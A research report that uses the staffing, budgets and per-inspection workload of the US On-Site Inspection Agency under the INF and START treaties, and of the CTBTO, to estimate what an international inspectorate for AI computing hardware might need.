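# Staffing and Budgets of the US On-Site Inspection Agency and the CTBTO Preparatory Commission, and What They Imply for an AI Compute Inspectorate

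## What the two organisations were set up to check

The On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA) was the part of the US Defense Department that carried out treaty inspections abroad and escorted foreign inspectors at American sites. It existed from 1988 until it merged into the Defense Threat Reduction Agency in 1998. The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) is an international body in Vienna that builds and runs a worldwide system for detecting nuclear explosions. Their long records of staffing and spending can help estimate what a proposed international inspectorate for AI computing hardware would need. The inspectorate would check declared chips, data centres and large training runs, and has no track record of its own. Because OSIA and the CTBTO do different work, a cost estimate based on the wrong one could be badly wrong.

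### Missiles at listed addresses

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty), which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km within three years. Verification relied on an attached memorandum, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, in which each government listed its missile bases, their coordinates and what stood at each one. The Soviet base at Postavy, in what is now Belarus, had nine SS-20 missiles, nine launchers and nine fixed structures to house them. Greenham Common in England had 101 American cruise missiles, five of them spares, and 29 launchers.

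The treaty also confined the missiles to the listed areas and facilities, except for trips between them of up to 25 days. A missile found anywhere else was a violation. Both governments updated the data every six months.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 took the same approach to long-range missiles and heavy bombers. It capped these forces, whereas the INF Treaty had abolished a whole class of weapon, so the counting had to continue for as long as the treaty lasted. The counting also had to be more detailed, because START limited warheads, and one missile can carry one warhead or ten. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 comparison of START with its 2010 successor New START, lists twelve types of on-site inspection under START.

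Those inspections were meant to confirm information that came mostly from satellites, radar and electronic surveillance, which arms controllers call national technical means, and from data the two governments exchanged. A few visits were enough because the host did not know which missile the inspectors would pick and had too little time to remove extra warheads and hide the evidence. Ten warhead inspections a year could not count the whole force, but they made it risky to keep undeclared weapons among declared ones. They were weaker against a stockpile hidden elsewhere. According to the Congressional Research Service, START would not have stopped a determined Soviet effort to build and hide some extra mobile missiles, but it would have made the effort more complicated and easier to detect.

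Inspectors have to visit a site to confirm a count, and the INF inspection protocol, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, sets out the procedure. In the first round of inspections, a team landed at an agreed airport, such as Moscow or Irkutsk, and between four and 48 hours later named the site it wanted to see. The host then had nine hours to get the team there. At the gate, the escorts stated how many missiles and launchers were present and handed over a diagram showing where they were. The inspectors had up to 24 hours, or 32 if the escorts agreed, to look into every building, vehicle and container large enough to hold a treaty item. They then had four hours to finish their report at the site.

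Every inspection occupied staff from both sides, because the host's escorts worked alongside the inspectors throughout. Escorts examined the inspectors' equipment at the airport, controlled the team's movements and took the photographs, since the inspectors could not use their own cameras. According to the presidential message on the treaty, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*, this was because short-notice inspections had to help verify Soviet compliance while protecting American and allied forces and facilities outside the treaty.

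The United States had no agency to inspect Soviet sites or escort Soviet inspectors when Reagan ordered the Secretary of Defense to create one in January 1988, according to the agency's official history, *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* (Willford, 1997). Many of its first enlisted staff were Russian linguists, who would interpret for American teams in the Soviet Union and escort Soviet teams in the United States. OSIA began with 40 people and had over 840 by the end of 1996, when it was also inspecting tanks and artillery in Europe and chemical weapons sites.

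### An explosion at no known address

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which forbids nuclear explosions everywhere, opened for signature on 24 September 1996. It has not entered into force because all 44 states listed in one of its annexes must first ratify it, as the CTBTO's *The Organization* explains. In the meantime, the CTBTO is preparing the verification system.

A ban on an event, such as a nuclear test, gives inspectors no list of sites to visit. A government planning a secret test will not declare the site, and inspecting random places at random times would find nothing. An explosion can instead be detected from the shock waves it sends through rock and water, the low-frequency sound it makes in the air, and the radioactive particles and gases it releases. Instruments must already be running when it happens, in enough places to cover every region. The CTBTO's International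 Monitoring System, planned at 321 stations and 16 laboratories, is designed to provide this coverage. Its stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna, where analysts locate events and help to separate earthquakes and mining blasts from possible tests.

Even after analysis, an underground explosion and a shallow earthquake may look alike from a distance, and sending a team to the site may be the only way to tell which it was. The CTBTO therefore has a third technical division, which prepares for on-site inspections. The dispute over how many inspections a test ban needs predates the organisation. According to the Congressional Research Service, the limited test ban of the 1960s left out underground explosions partly because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on the number.

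Costs change differently over time in the two systems. The INF Treaty allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five, a total of 185 per side over 13 years (own arithmetic). An agency whose work is set by quotas can shrink as they fall, or move its staff to another treaty, as OSIA did. A monitoring station costs about the same to run whether or not it detects anything suspicious that year, and a reserve inspection team has to keep training even though it may never be sent.

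### The kinds of inspection

An *inventory inspection* is a visit to a declared site to check that what is there matches what its owner declared.

*Baseline inspections* are the first round of inventory inspections, which check the starting declaration. Under the INF Treaty, they all had to take place between the 30th and the 90th day after entry into force. START allowed one at each declared facility between day 45 and day 165. These deadlines create a peak of work at the start, when the inspectors have the least experience.

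A *short-notice inspection* is a later visit to a site that the inspecting side names only once its team is in the country. These visits count against an annual quota. START allowed each side 28 random, short-notice inspections a year: 15 to check updated data or visit suspect sites, 10 to count warheads and 3 at formerly declared facilities. New START allowed 18, but the Congressional Research Service treats the two totals as roughly equivalent because one New START visit could check both the missiles and their warheads. The cost per inspection under one treaty is therefore a poor guide to the cost under another unless the visits check similar things.

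Treaties that require destruction add two more types of inspection. In an *elimination inspection*, the team confirms that the owner has destroyed a weapon by the agreed method, and in a *closeout inspection*, it confirms that a base has stopped its treaty-limited activity.

In *portal monitoring*, resident inspectors continuously watch what leaves a factory. Under START, a fence surrounded the whole plant, and all vehicles large enough to carry a treaty item had to use a single gate equipped with scales and measuring devices. The INF Treaty allowed the United States to monitor the plant at Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union assembled a permitted missile with a stage that looked like one from the banned SS-20. Soviet inspectors likewise monitored a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II.

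A *challenge inspection* is one that a state requests because it suspects a violation. A CTBT challenge inspection may go to a place that no government has ever declared, but no state can request one until the treaty is in force. START's suspect-site inspections were more limited, covering only a small number of places already listed in the treaty's database. The CTBT calls its challenge inspections "on-site inspections", but in OSIA's name the term covers every type of visit. This report therefore uses "challenge inspection" for the CTBT's kind wherever the two might be confused.

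### Who pays

OSIA was funded from the US defence budget. Under the INF protocol, the host government provided visiting teams with meals, lodging, transport and medical care, and the visiting government paid for the fuel and servicing of its own aircraft. But for portal monitoring, the government that sent the resident inspectors paid all the costs of their stay.

These rules affect any average taken from OSIA's accounts. The agency's cost for inspecting a Soviet base excludes what Moscow spent on escorts and hospitality, while its total budget includes escorting Soviet teams around American bases. Dividing that total by the number of American visits abroad would overstate the cost of each visit. Leaving out satellites has the opposite effect. The United States would have operated them without any treaty, as the Congressional Research Service points out, so OSIA bore none of their cost. An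 international inspectorate without its own satellites would have to get comparable information from member states or pay for it.

The CTBTO is funded mainly by assessed contributions, billing each member state for a share of its budget. The 2026 budget is US$139.31 million. It covers the sensor network, the data centre and preparation for inspections, so it includes much of the detection work that national intelligence services did for INF and START. Member states still make the final judgement on whether an event was a nuclear test, and they pay for the work of reaching it.

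### Accounting rules

Some of OSIA's figures are for operation and maintenance (O&M), the US defence budget category for running costs such as civilian salaries, travel and supplies. O&M excludes major purchases and military pay, which is a large omission for an agency with many uniformed staff, including the officers who led its inspection teams. O&M figures are therefore a lower bound on what OSIA cost the United States, and comparing them with the CTBTO's budget, which includes staff salaries, requires adding an estimate of military pay.

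A budget is the sum that a legislature or group of member states approves in advance, while expenditure is what the organisation actually spends. The two differ when a treaty enters into force later than planned, as happened with START, which was signed in July 1991 but did not enter into force until December 1994. Forecasts are the least reliable figures because they depend on guesses about how many inspections will take place. The following sections label each figure as a budget, expenditure or forecast where the source does. "Own arithmetic" marks results calculated for this report.

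Past sums are in 2025 dollars, converted with the official US consumer price index for all urban consumers (CPI-U). The conversion factor for each year is the 2025 average of the index divided by that year's average. The Idaho Department of Labor's *Consumer Price Index (CPI-U)* (2026) reprints the annual averages.

| Year | Index, annual average (1982–84 = 100) | Factor to 2025 dollars (own arithmetic) |
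|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 124.0 | 2.596 |
| 1991 | 136.2 | 2.364 |
| 1996 | 156.9 | 2.052 |
| 2025 | 321.943 | 1.000 |

For a sum of $10 million in 1991, the calculation is 10 × 321.943 ÷ 136.2, which gives $23.6 million in 2025 dollars.

The federal government shutdown prevented the collection of prices in October 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* explains that the index's average for the year uses the 11 published months. Using the midpoint of September and November for October would raise the average by less than 0.1 per cent (own arithmetic), too little to affect any conclusion about staffing or cost.

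Fiscal years cause a slightly larger error. US fiscal year 1989 ran from October 1988 to September 1989, when prices were slightly lower than in calendar 1989, so the 1989 factor understates a fiscal-year sum by about 1.2 per cent. For 1991 and 1996 the error is below 1 per cent (own arithmetic throughout). Sums for 2026 stay as published, which overstates them by about 3 per cent relative to 2025 dollars, judging by prices in the first six months of 2026.

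Another problem is that a consumer index tracks the prices households pay, while an inspection agency pays for linguists, engineers and military flights, whose costs may have risen faster or slower. The converted figures are good enough to show whether an inspection cost tens of thousands of dollars or millions, but a difference of 10 or 20 per cent between two of them means little.

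## How the On-Site Inspection Agency was staffed and funded

### The first estimate and the first full year

Planners had to guess at OSIA's size before it had any staff. On 1 December 1987, a week before Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, a ten-person military task force under Brigadier General Eugene Daniel began planning how the United States would carry out its side of the inspections. "There was no money," Daniel later recalled. According to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), the agency's official history of those years, the initial estimates were as many as 400 people and over $120 million a year to cover a headquarters, field offices in the United States, Western Europe and Japan, permanent monitoring of a Soviet missile plant, and an escort operation at an American one.

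The task force considered placing the new body in either the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a civilian agency that helped negotiate treaties, or the Defense Department. In fiscal 1987 the arms control agency had 188 people and $29 million, while the Defense Department had 3.3 million people and $293 billion. The inspection budget would have been about four times the arms control agency's entire budget (own arithmetic). Daniel's team concluded that the arms control agency would have to borrow defence staff for up to three years, and the service chiefs were uneasy about Soviet inspectors on their bases. The task force therefore recommended the Defense Department, over objections from officials at the State Department and the arms control agency who wanted a larger role. Congress later judged that this had protected sensitive military assets and met the treaty's obligations cost-effectively.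 It also makes the inspection agency's full cost harder to determine, because the agency can use Defense Department people and aircraft without their full cost appearing in its own budget.

In fiscal 1989, its first full year of inspections, OSIA had about 200 civilian and military staff and an operation and maintenance budget of $40 million, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Report on the Fiscal Year 1989 Evaluation* (1989). That was half the staff and a third of the money that had been estimated. In 2025 dollars, the budget was about $104 million and the estimate about $312 million, using the 1989 inflation factor for both (own arithmetic).

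The two sums may not cover the same things. The $40 million is only for O&M, while Harahan gives no breakdown of the estimate. O&M excludes military pay, but that alone cannot explain the $80 million gap. If all 200 staff had been in uniform and had cost an assumed $50,000 each, their pay would have added only $10 million (own arithmetic). The rest could be equipment and housing for the inspectors at the Soviet plant, flights, or overestimation. The two headcounts may not be comparable either, because OSIA also used people on temporary duty from elsewhere in the government, and the planners may have counted some of them among the 400.

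The 1989 figure of $40 million is also low because of timing. American teams finished the baseline inspections on 29 August 1988, and fiscal 1989 began on 1 October. The figure therefore covers a year of routine operations. It excludes the treaty's busiest two months, when US teams carried out 133 inspections, as well as the training and equipment purchases that came before them.

On these figures OSIA spent about $200,000 in O&M per member of staff in 1989, or $519,000 in 2025 dollars (own arithmetic). That ratio is a poor guide to the agency's later budgets. In 1989 the costs of a round-the-clock post at a Soviet factory and offices on three continents were spread over a small staff, and those costs did not have to double when the staff did. The notes on Harahan's budget chart for fiscal 1988 to 1991 add that the treaty was in force for only part of 1988, and that by 1991 the agency was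 also preparing for several other agreements. The calculations here therefore use only the 1989 budget and rely on staff numbers for later years.

### Divisions and field offices

OSIA's operations directorate had two divisions. The inspection division prepared and sent the American teams that visited 130 Soviet sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The escort division received Soviet teams at 31 American sites in the United States and Western Europe. A separate portal monitoring directorate ran the resident inspections at Votkinsk and the escort operation at Magna. The support directorate handled personnel, budget, purchasing and travel, and arranged military flights. Even at 200 people, OSIA had to run the internal financial controls that federal law requires of every agency. In 1989 the Inspector General's auditors found that some of its managers lacked the training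 to run them.

The escort division had fewer sites to cover than the inspection division, but it could not choose when inspections took place. The treaty named seven airports where Soviet teams inspecting American missiles could land, two in the United States and five in Western Europe, and escorts had to be ready at all of them. OSIA opened field offices in Washington and at Travis Air Force Base, near San Francisco, for the American airports. Its Frankfurt office met teams landing in West Germany and sent escorts to Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy and Britain when necessary.

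Frankfurt was also the gateway for American inspectors going to the Soviet Union. Most gathered in Washington, flew to Frankfurt as a group, and received their equipment and final instructions there before going on to Moscow. Teams bound for the eastern Soviet Union did the same at Yokota Air Base near Tokyo.

The treaty also required an accredited diplomat to meet each inspection aircraft as soon as it landed. The United States expected to make more than 150 inspections in the first year, too many for an embassy to handle alongside its other work. In June 1988 it therefore set up an Arms Control Implementation Unit in the Moscow embassy, with a smaller group to meet flights in Siberia. The State Department and OSIA jointly staffed and funded the unit.

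A standard INF team had ten members: a chief, a deputy, at least two linguists and weapons specialists. Since the United States had no experienced treaty inspectors, General Roland Lajoie, the first director, looked for people who already knew one part of the work. Some officers had served in the American missile units that the treaty would abolish. Others had been military attachés in the Soviet Union, and several of the first team chiefs held advanced degrees in Soviet studies or Russian. Three deputy directors came from outside the Defense Department, one each from the State Department, the arms control agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation. The FBI's nominee handled counterintelligence.

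The treaty let each side list up to 200 inspectors, 200 portal monitors and 200 aircrew, but the permanent staff could be much smaller. Congress later told the director to build a database of people the agency could assign, borrow or hire, which gave it a reserve of staff without a permanent payroll.

### Growth from one treaty to many

OSIA's staff rose about twentyfold in nine years. In the table, the figure for 1994 comes from a later encyclopedia entry by Harahan.

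| Date | Staff | Main work at the time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1988 | 40 | Preparing for INF inspections | Willford |
| Fiscal 1989 | about 200 | INF inspections, escorts and factory monitoring | Inspector General |
| End of 1990 | 241 | INF, and planning for new treaties | Willford |
| End of 1991 | 517 | Preparing for conventional forces, strategic arms and chemical weapons agreements | Willford |
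| 1992 | over 600 | First conventional forces inspections | Willford |
| 1994 | 760 | Conventional forces inspections, preparing for START | Harahan |
| End of 1996 | over 840 | START and conventional forces inspections | Willford |

The INF Treaty explains the agency's growth to about 200 staff, but very little of its growth after that. American teams carried out 244 INF inspections in the treaty's first year, 102 in the second and 75 in the third. Soviet teams, which needed American escorts, carried out 96, 46 and 65 (own calculation from Harahan's running totals). By the spring of 1991 the yearly total for both sides had fallen by more than half, yet the agency was in the middle of the largest staff increase in its history.

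The new work came about because President George H. W. Bush told OSIA in May 1990 to prepare for several treaties that were still under negotiation. The most demanding at first was the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 states signed in November 1990. It limited the numbers of tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and helicopters, and allowed inspectors from many countries to check compliance. The treaty had six official languages and allowed multinational teams, so OSIA, which had been built around Russian linguists, needed linguists in other languages, along with more team chiefs, inspectors and liaison officers. Willford attributes much of the 1991 increase to this treaty. The effect is clearest in Europe, where OSIA's detachment grew from 20 people to 120.

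If all those 100 posts were added in 1991, they made up 36 per cent of that year's increase of 276 (own arithmetic). CFE's share was probably higher, because some of its planners, linguists and support staff worked at headquarters.

START's share of OSIA's growth is harder to isolate because *A New Era in Arms Control*, a brochure the agency issued around 1996, lists START and CFE together as the main causes and does not divide the increase between them. According to the brochure, OSIA recruited, trained and certified 12 START inspection teams while governments were ratifying the treaty. If each team had ten members, like an INF team, that would be about 120 people (own arithmetic). Some may have been INF inspectors with less to do than before, in which case START added fewer new posts.

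Taken at face value, 100 posts for CFE in Europe and 120 START inspectors account for a little over a third of the roughly 600 people OSIA added between 1990 and 1996 (own arithmetic). Counting escorts and headquarters staff for the same two treaties would raise that share, as would counting the embassy posts added after the breakup of the Soviet Union. By the mid-1990s OSIA had implementation units in Moscow, Minsk, Kiev and Almaty, compared with one unit in 1988.

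OSIA staff also had other assignments, some unrelated to counting weapons. In 1992, 120 of them helped distribute food and medicine in the former Soviet Union, because the agency had the linguists and knew the country. That was about a fifth of a staff of 600 (own arithmetic), though not all of them served the full five months. OSIA also kept at least nine people working for the United Nations inspectors in Iraq, and more than two dozen helped check how former Soviet states used American equipment for dismantling weapons. Dividing OSIA's whole staff in the 1990s by its number of inspections would therefore overstate how many people each inspection needed.

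OSIA did much of its hiring well before the inspections the new staff would carry out. It more than doubled in size in 1991, but the first CFE inspections took place in July 1992 and START did not enter into force until December 1994. From May 1991 the agency practiced by running about 100 mock CFE inspections. During the treaty's 120-day baseline period, its teams carried out 44 real inspections and received 23 at American bases. By the end of November 1995 they had made 237 CFE inspections. An inspectorate that waits for a treaty to take effect before it hires will miss the baseline period, but early hiring means paying trained people through any delay in ratification, and the wait for START lasted more than three years.

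The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, drew a similar lesson from the INF experience. Its *Arms Control* (1991), the unclassified version of a classified report, advised identifying and hiring inspectors, escorts and linguists four to six months before a treaty takes effect, and funding the start-up before ratification. In 1988 OSIA had less than five months between its first day of work and the first inspections. Some experts had expected ratification as early as April, which would have left OSIA less than three months.

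The staff figures stop at the end of 1996, well over a year before the 1998 merger, so they do not show whether the agency was still growing when it merged.

### Costs outside the agency's budget

In 1991, GAO tried to determine the cost and staffing needed to carry out the INF Treaty. The cost was hard to establish because federal agencies did not always record their treaty spending separately. The cost figures also left out the salaries of full-time military personnel, some full-time civilians, and everyone on temporary duty. Those omissions cover much of the On-Site Inspection Agency's workforce, since officers ran the agency and borrowed specialists made up part of its staff.

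It is also unclear whether the $40 million for 1989 includes the cost of operating the inspection flights. At first, all American inspection teams flew to and from the Soviet Union and its allies on US Air Force aircraft with military crews, and OSIA's support directorate arranged the flights. An international inspectorate with no air force would have to buy tickets or charter aircraft, and that cost would appear in its accounts.

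Bases also had to prepare for inspections. Between April and June 1988, OSIA staged full-scale mock inspections at 31 INF facilities in the United States and Europe, with help from the Army and the Air Force. The pay of the soldiers who took part would normally come from their own service's budget. From 1992 the agency also ran a programme that helped government sites and defence companies protect secrets during inspections. This cost arises whenever an inspected site holds something valuable besides the items the treaty lists.

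The largest cost missing from the agency's budget may be intelligence. In January 1988, the *Los Angeles Times* article *Pentagon Agency to Check Treaty Compliance* reported that the United States would spend heavily to upgrade spy satellites and other electronic surveillance, as well as millions on monitoring gear at Votkinsk. The Congressional Budget Office's *Costs of Treaty Verification and Compliance* (1990) covers the costs of satellites and inspections in separate chapters.

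OSIA's inspectors recorded what they saw, and officials in other departments judged whether it showed compliance. GAO found numerous federal departments and agencies involved in interpreting the treaty, judging Soviet compliance and setting policy, along with several private contractors and foreign governments. The work was divided similarly under the CFE Treaty. According to GAO's *Conventional Arms Control* (1993), the State Department, the Defense Department and the arms control agency ran that treaty from day to day, while OSIA supplied inspectors and escorts. OSIA's figure of 840 excludes staff in those departments.

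Allied governments also shared the work. Only the United States and the Soviet Union were parties to the INF Treaty, but many of the missiles were in other countries, which had to consent to the inspections, according to *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. Five West European governments agreed to let Soviet inspectors visit American missile sites on their territory. Inspections also affected private companies, since Soviet inspectors kept watch around the clock outside a working rocket plant in Utah owned by the Hercules company. GAO recommended that future negotiators give such companies a chance to respond to proposals affecting their property.

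## What one INF inventory inspection took in people and money

The first American inspection was a baseline inspection of the Soviet SS-20 base at Rechitsa in July 1988. Harahan describes it in enough detail to estimate the people and money it took, which OSIA's budget and headcount don't show for a single visit.

### Rehearsals

The mock inspections began at Greenham Common on 7 April 1988. Two senior OSIA officers had recommended a delay, partly because several team chiefs were unavailable. General Lajoie refused because the Senate could have approved the treaty within weeks. During rehearsals, the inspecting team spoke Russian, worked from the real site diagrams and usually went over the whole site twice.

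The mock inspections involved hundreds of inspectors and escorts and several thousand people from the missile units. By the end, nearly all the inspectors and escorts had taken part in at least one. Lieutenant Colonel Robert Yablonski, a senior escort, thought the rehearsals were among the wisest things the agency did. They also taught him that OSIA had no resources of its own and had to get everyone else to do what the treaty required.

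### From Frankfurt to a signed report

Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley led the team to Rechitsa. Sixteen hours before the team was due to land, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, the State Department office that exchanged treaty messages with Moscow, sent its Soviet counterpart the arrival time and the names of the team and aircrew. The message also gave the time when Kelley would name the site, but did not identify the site.

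The team flew from Frankfurt and landed on the morning of 1 July in Moscow, where Soviet escorts under Colonel Ivan Abrosimov and officials from the American embassy met it. After the minimum wait, Kelley named Rechitsa, and the escorts took the team there by plane and bus. The base commander spent about an hour explaining the site diagram, the exact number of treaty items present and the safety hazards. The inspection began at 4:01 a.m. local time on 2 July and lasted about eight hours. Kelley then wrote the report in English and Russian with the help of his linguists. He and Abrosimov signed two copies, one for each government, and the team returned to Moscow the same day.

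| Step | Treaty limit | At Rechitsa |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before landing | At least 16 hours | 16 hours |
| Naming the site after landing | 4 to 48 hours | After the 4-hour minimum |
| Journey to the site | Up to 9 hours | Within the limit |
| Briefing | About 1 hour | About 1 hour |
| Inspection | 24 hours, or 32 by agreement | About 8 hours |
| Report and departure | 4 hours, with the report due within 2 | Signed at the site |

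A team that used every hour allowed could have spent 86 hours between landing and leaving the site, or 94 with the extension (own arithmetic). Inspecting some of the larger Soviet bases took much more of the 24 hours than inspecting Rechitsa did.

The equipment was simple, and the inspectors had to carry it to the site by hand. A list the two governments agreed on in December 1989 allowed each American inspector two tape measures, a plumb bob, a tape for measuring diameters, a flashlight, a compass and tamper-indicating seals. The team shared four portable scales, two Polaroid cameras and a radiation detector, which it used mainly on later short-notice visits.

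Inspectors identified the items they were counting by comparing their length, diameter and weight with the published dimensions of each missile. In the summer of 1988, a special American team under Commander John Williams travelled to six Soviet sites where missiles were to be destroyed. The team measured one randomly chosen missile, launcher and piece of support equipment of each type, and every later American team used these measurements.

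### How many inspections there were

Sources differ on the number of American baseline inspections. Harahan gives 114 inspections covering 129 sites, which is every declared Soviet site except the Votkinsk plant, where resident inspectors were stationed instead. Another total is 133 in 60 days. That may be a count of facilities, since an OSIA official recalls in the National Academies Press' *Challenges for the 1990s* having to visit 133 facilities in those two months. The calculations below use 114 and also give the result for 133 where the difference matters. Soviet teams made 31 baseline inspections in the same 60 days.

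| Treaty year (June to May) | American, running total | American, in the year | Soviet, running total | Soviet, in the year | Both sides, in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–89 | 244 | 244 | 96 | 96 | 340 |
| 1989–90 | 346 | 102 | 142 | 46 | 148 |
| 1990–91 | 421 | 75 | 207 | 65 | 140 |

The yearly figures are this report's calculations from running totals. About half of the first year's American inspections took place in the first two months of inspecting. In the second year, the 102 American inspections included 36 closeouts and, if the teams used their full quota, 20 short-notice visits. That would leave 46, most of which were probably elimination inspections.

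Demand rose again shortly before the deadline. Both governments had to destroy their last missiles by 31 May 1991 and wanted to use up that year's quota of short-notice inspections. Between March and May, more than 350 American inspectors went to the Soviet Union and another 350 people helped escort Soviet teams. At ten inspectors per team, that is about 35 American inspections, nearly half the year's total (own arithmetic).

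After a few last closeouts that summer, only short-notice visits and factory monitoring remained. An OSIA fact sheet from after the Soviet breakup, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists 452 American inspections since July 1988, only 31 more than the total for May 1991 (own arithmetic).

### Person-days

Ten inspectors spent eight hours each at Rechitsa, or ten person-days on site. Preparation and travel took far longer. The estimate here allows ten days per inspector: two for preparation and briefing, two for travel to Frankfurt or Yokota and rest, three in the Soviet Union, one for the flight home, and two for debriefing and paperwork. A team of ten would use 100 person-days per mission (own assumption and arithmetic).

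The record of summer 1988 suggests a somewhat lower figure for teams that stayed overseas between missions. Kelley's team was back at Moscow airport on 7 July, six days after it first landed, which implies 60 person-days per mission. OSIA's 20 teams had 200 inspectors, who could supply at most 12,000 person-days in 60 days. That is at most 105 person-days per inspection if there were 114 inspections, or 90 if there were 133. The true figure was lower because by mid-August four teams were also watching missiles being destroyed (own arithmetic throughout).

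The treaty's deadline left almost no slack for the baseline inspections. At 60 to 100 person-days per mission, they needed between 114 and 190 inspectors working every day. With the higher count of 133 missions, the upper end rises to 222, more than the 200 inspectors the treaty allowed on the list at any one time (own arithmetic).

Lieutenant Tamara McKenna, a Coast Guard linguist, recalled that teams grew tired near the end of the baseline period, when some people had been away from home for two or three months. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Critical Logistical Infrastructure*, which reproduces part of Harahan's history, fewer than 15 of the 120 people assigned to OSIA were in Washington at times that summer. By mid-March the agency had chosen 200 inspectors and 50 escorts, so at least 130 of them must have come from outside the staff of 120 (own arithmetic).

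Escorting Soviet teams also required people, though they travelled less. The next table assumes that each Soviet visit took ten escorts five days, or 50 person-days, that each American inspection took 100 person-days, and that each person works 220 days a year. The last row covers a year in which each side makes only its 15 short-notice visits, the annual quota from the treaty's fourth year to its eighth.

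| Year | American inspections | Soviet visits escorted | Person-days | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–89 | 244 | 96 | 29,200 | 133 |
| 1989–90 | 102 | 46 | 12,500 | 57 |
| 1990–91 | 75 | 65 | 10,750 | 49 |
| Quota visits only | 15 | 15 | 2,250 | 10 |

All the staffing figures are this report's own calculations. The first three rows are probably too low because elimination teams could have 20 members and might stay for two weeks. In 1988, Lieutenant Colonel Nicholas Troyan's ten-person team spent about two weeks at each of two elimination sites, then flew to the Pacific coast for a closeout inspection. The team travelled 37,000 kilometres in five weeks and used 350 person-days, or about 117 for each of its three inspections.

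McKenna's own record of 34 inspections in two years provides a separate check. If every inspector had travelled as often, about 100 people could have filled the ten places on each of the 346 American inspections in that time (own arithmetic). The actual number needed was probably larger, since linguists may have travelled more than missile specialists.

In a quota-only year, the 15 American visits need the equivalent of seven full-time inspectors, fewer than one team (own arithmetic). OSIA could not have managed with seven, because each visit could use ten people with different skills. Two teams would be a more realistic minimum, to cover illness, leave and visits scheduled close together. The peak required roughly six to ten times as many inspectors as two teams (own arithmetic).

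Demand for escorts had its own peak on the first day, 1 July, when 72 Soviet inspectors landed together at Travis Air Force Base in California. Of these, 22 were going to the rocket plant at Magna and the other 50 formed five inspection teams. Assigning one escort to each inspector on those teams would have taken all 50 escorts that OSIA had picked by March for its three field offices (own arithmetic).

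### Cost per mission

OSIA's $40 million O&M budget for fiscal 1989 works out to about $118,000 for each of the 340 missions in the first treaty year, including escorted Soviet visits. But the treaty year began four months before the fiscal year, so the mission count includes a surge of baseline inspections that the budget doesn't cover.

A better count for fiscal 1989 is the first treaty year's missions, minus the baseline inspections, plus a third of the second year's missions. This gives between 225 and 245 missions, depending on whether American teams made 133 or 114 baseline inspections. The count is still slightly too high because it includes closeouts and eliminations from the summer of 1988.

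The portal operation distorts the result more, because the $40 million also paid for round-the-clock monitoring at Votkinsk and for escorts at Magna. The third row of the table is based on the assumption that this work took between a quarter and half of the budget. All figures in the table are this report's own calculations.

| Method | Cost per mission, 1989 dollars | Cost per mission, 2025 dollars |
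|---|---|---|
| Whole budget, 340 missions | $118,000 | $305,000 |
| Whole budget, 225 to 245 missions | $163,000 to $178,000 | $424,000 to $462,000 |
| Budget without portal work, 225 to 245 missions | $82,000 to $133,000 | $212,000 to $346,000 |
| Pay for 100 person-days, at an assumed $50,000 a year | $23,000 | $59,000 |

The O&M budget excludes military pay. Adding that pay to the second and third rows gives about $250,000 to $500,000 per mission in 2025 dollars, excluding flights. The lower figure is more plausible for an extra inspection by an existing agency, because much of the budget paid for offices and support staff that OSIA needed regardless of how many teams it sent.

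Flights could have doubled the cost of an inspection. Scheduled airlines could not have moved Soviet teams to American sites in Europe within the treaty's nine-hour limit, so planners considered leasing a fleet of commercial aircraft. They estimated that this would cost over $50 million a year, more than OSIA's O&M budget for 1989, and turned to the Air Force instead. Spread over the first treaty year's 340 missions, the lease would have cost $147,000 per mission, or about $382,000 in 2025 dollars (own arithmetic, using the 1989 conversion factor). The Air Force's cost may have been lower, but the lease is a better guide for an inspectorate that has no aircraft and faces similarly short deadlines.

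Official studies from the period offer little to check these estimates against. *Verification Technologies* (1990), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, drew on the INF experience to advise on START. It discussed monitoring costs mostly qualitatively, and the office published only a summary because the full report was secret. The gaps in agencies' records that hampered GAO in 1991 also affect these estimates.

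### What the inspections found

During the baseline period, the two sides' inspectors recorded 7,681 treaty items, including missiles, launchers and support equipment. The declarations of 1 June listed 7,771, of which 5,439 were Soviet and 2,332 American. The difference of 90, about 1 per cent (own arithmetic), does not mean that anything was missing, because nobody did a baseline inspection at Votkinsk and the Soviet Union began destroying missiles on 22 July, before the baseline period ended.

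The public record contains little about what individual teams found. After an inspection in Czechoslovakia that July, Kelley told reporters that his team had drawn its conclusions but that he was not authorised to release them. In January 1989, Lajoie told a Latvian newspaper that about 150 inspections had shown the missiles disappearing as agreed. He had said in an interview the previous September that the inspections had increased American confidence in Soviet compliance at the sites that teams visited, but that INF was "not an anytime/anywhere regime".

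Inspectors could question anything that did not match the treaty documents, such as a building that differed from its description. If the escort's explanation did not satisfy them, they could record the problem in the inspection report and have the escort photograph it. Officials in the two capitals then decided whether to take it to the Special Verification Commission, a joint US-Soviet body in Geneva that handled compliance questions.

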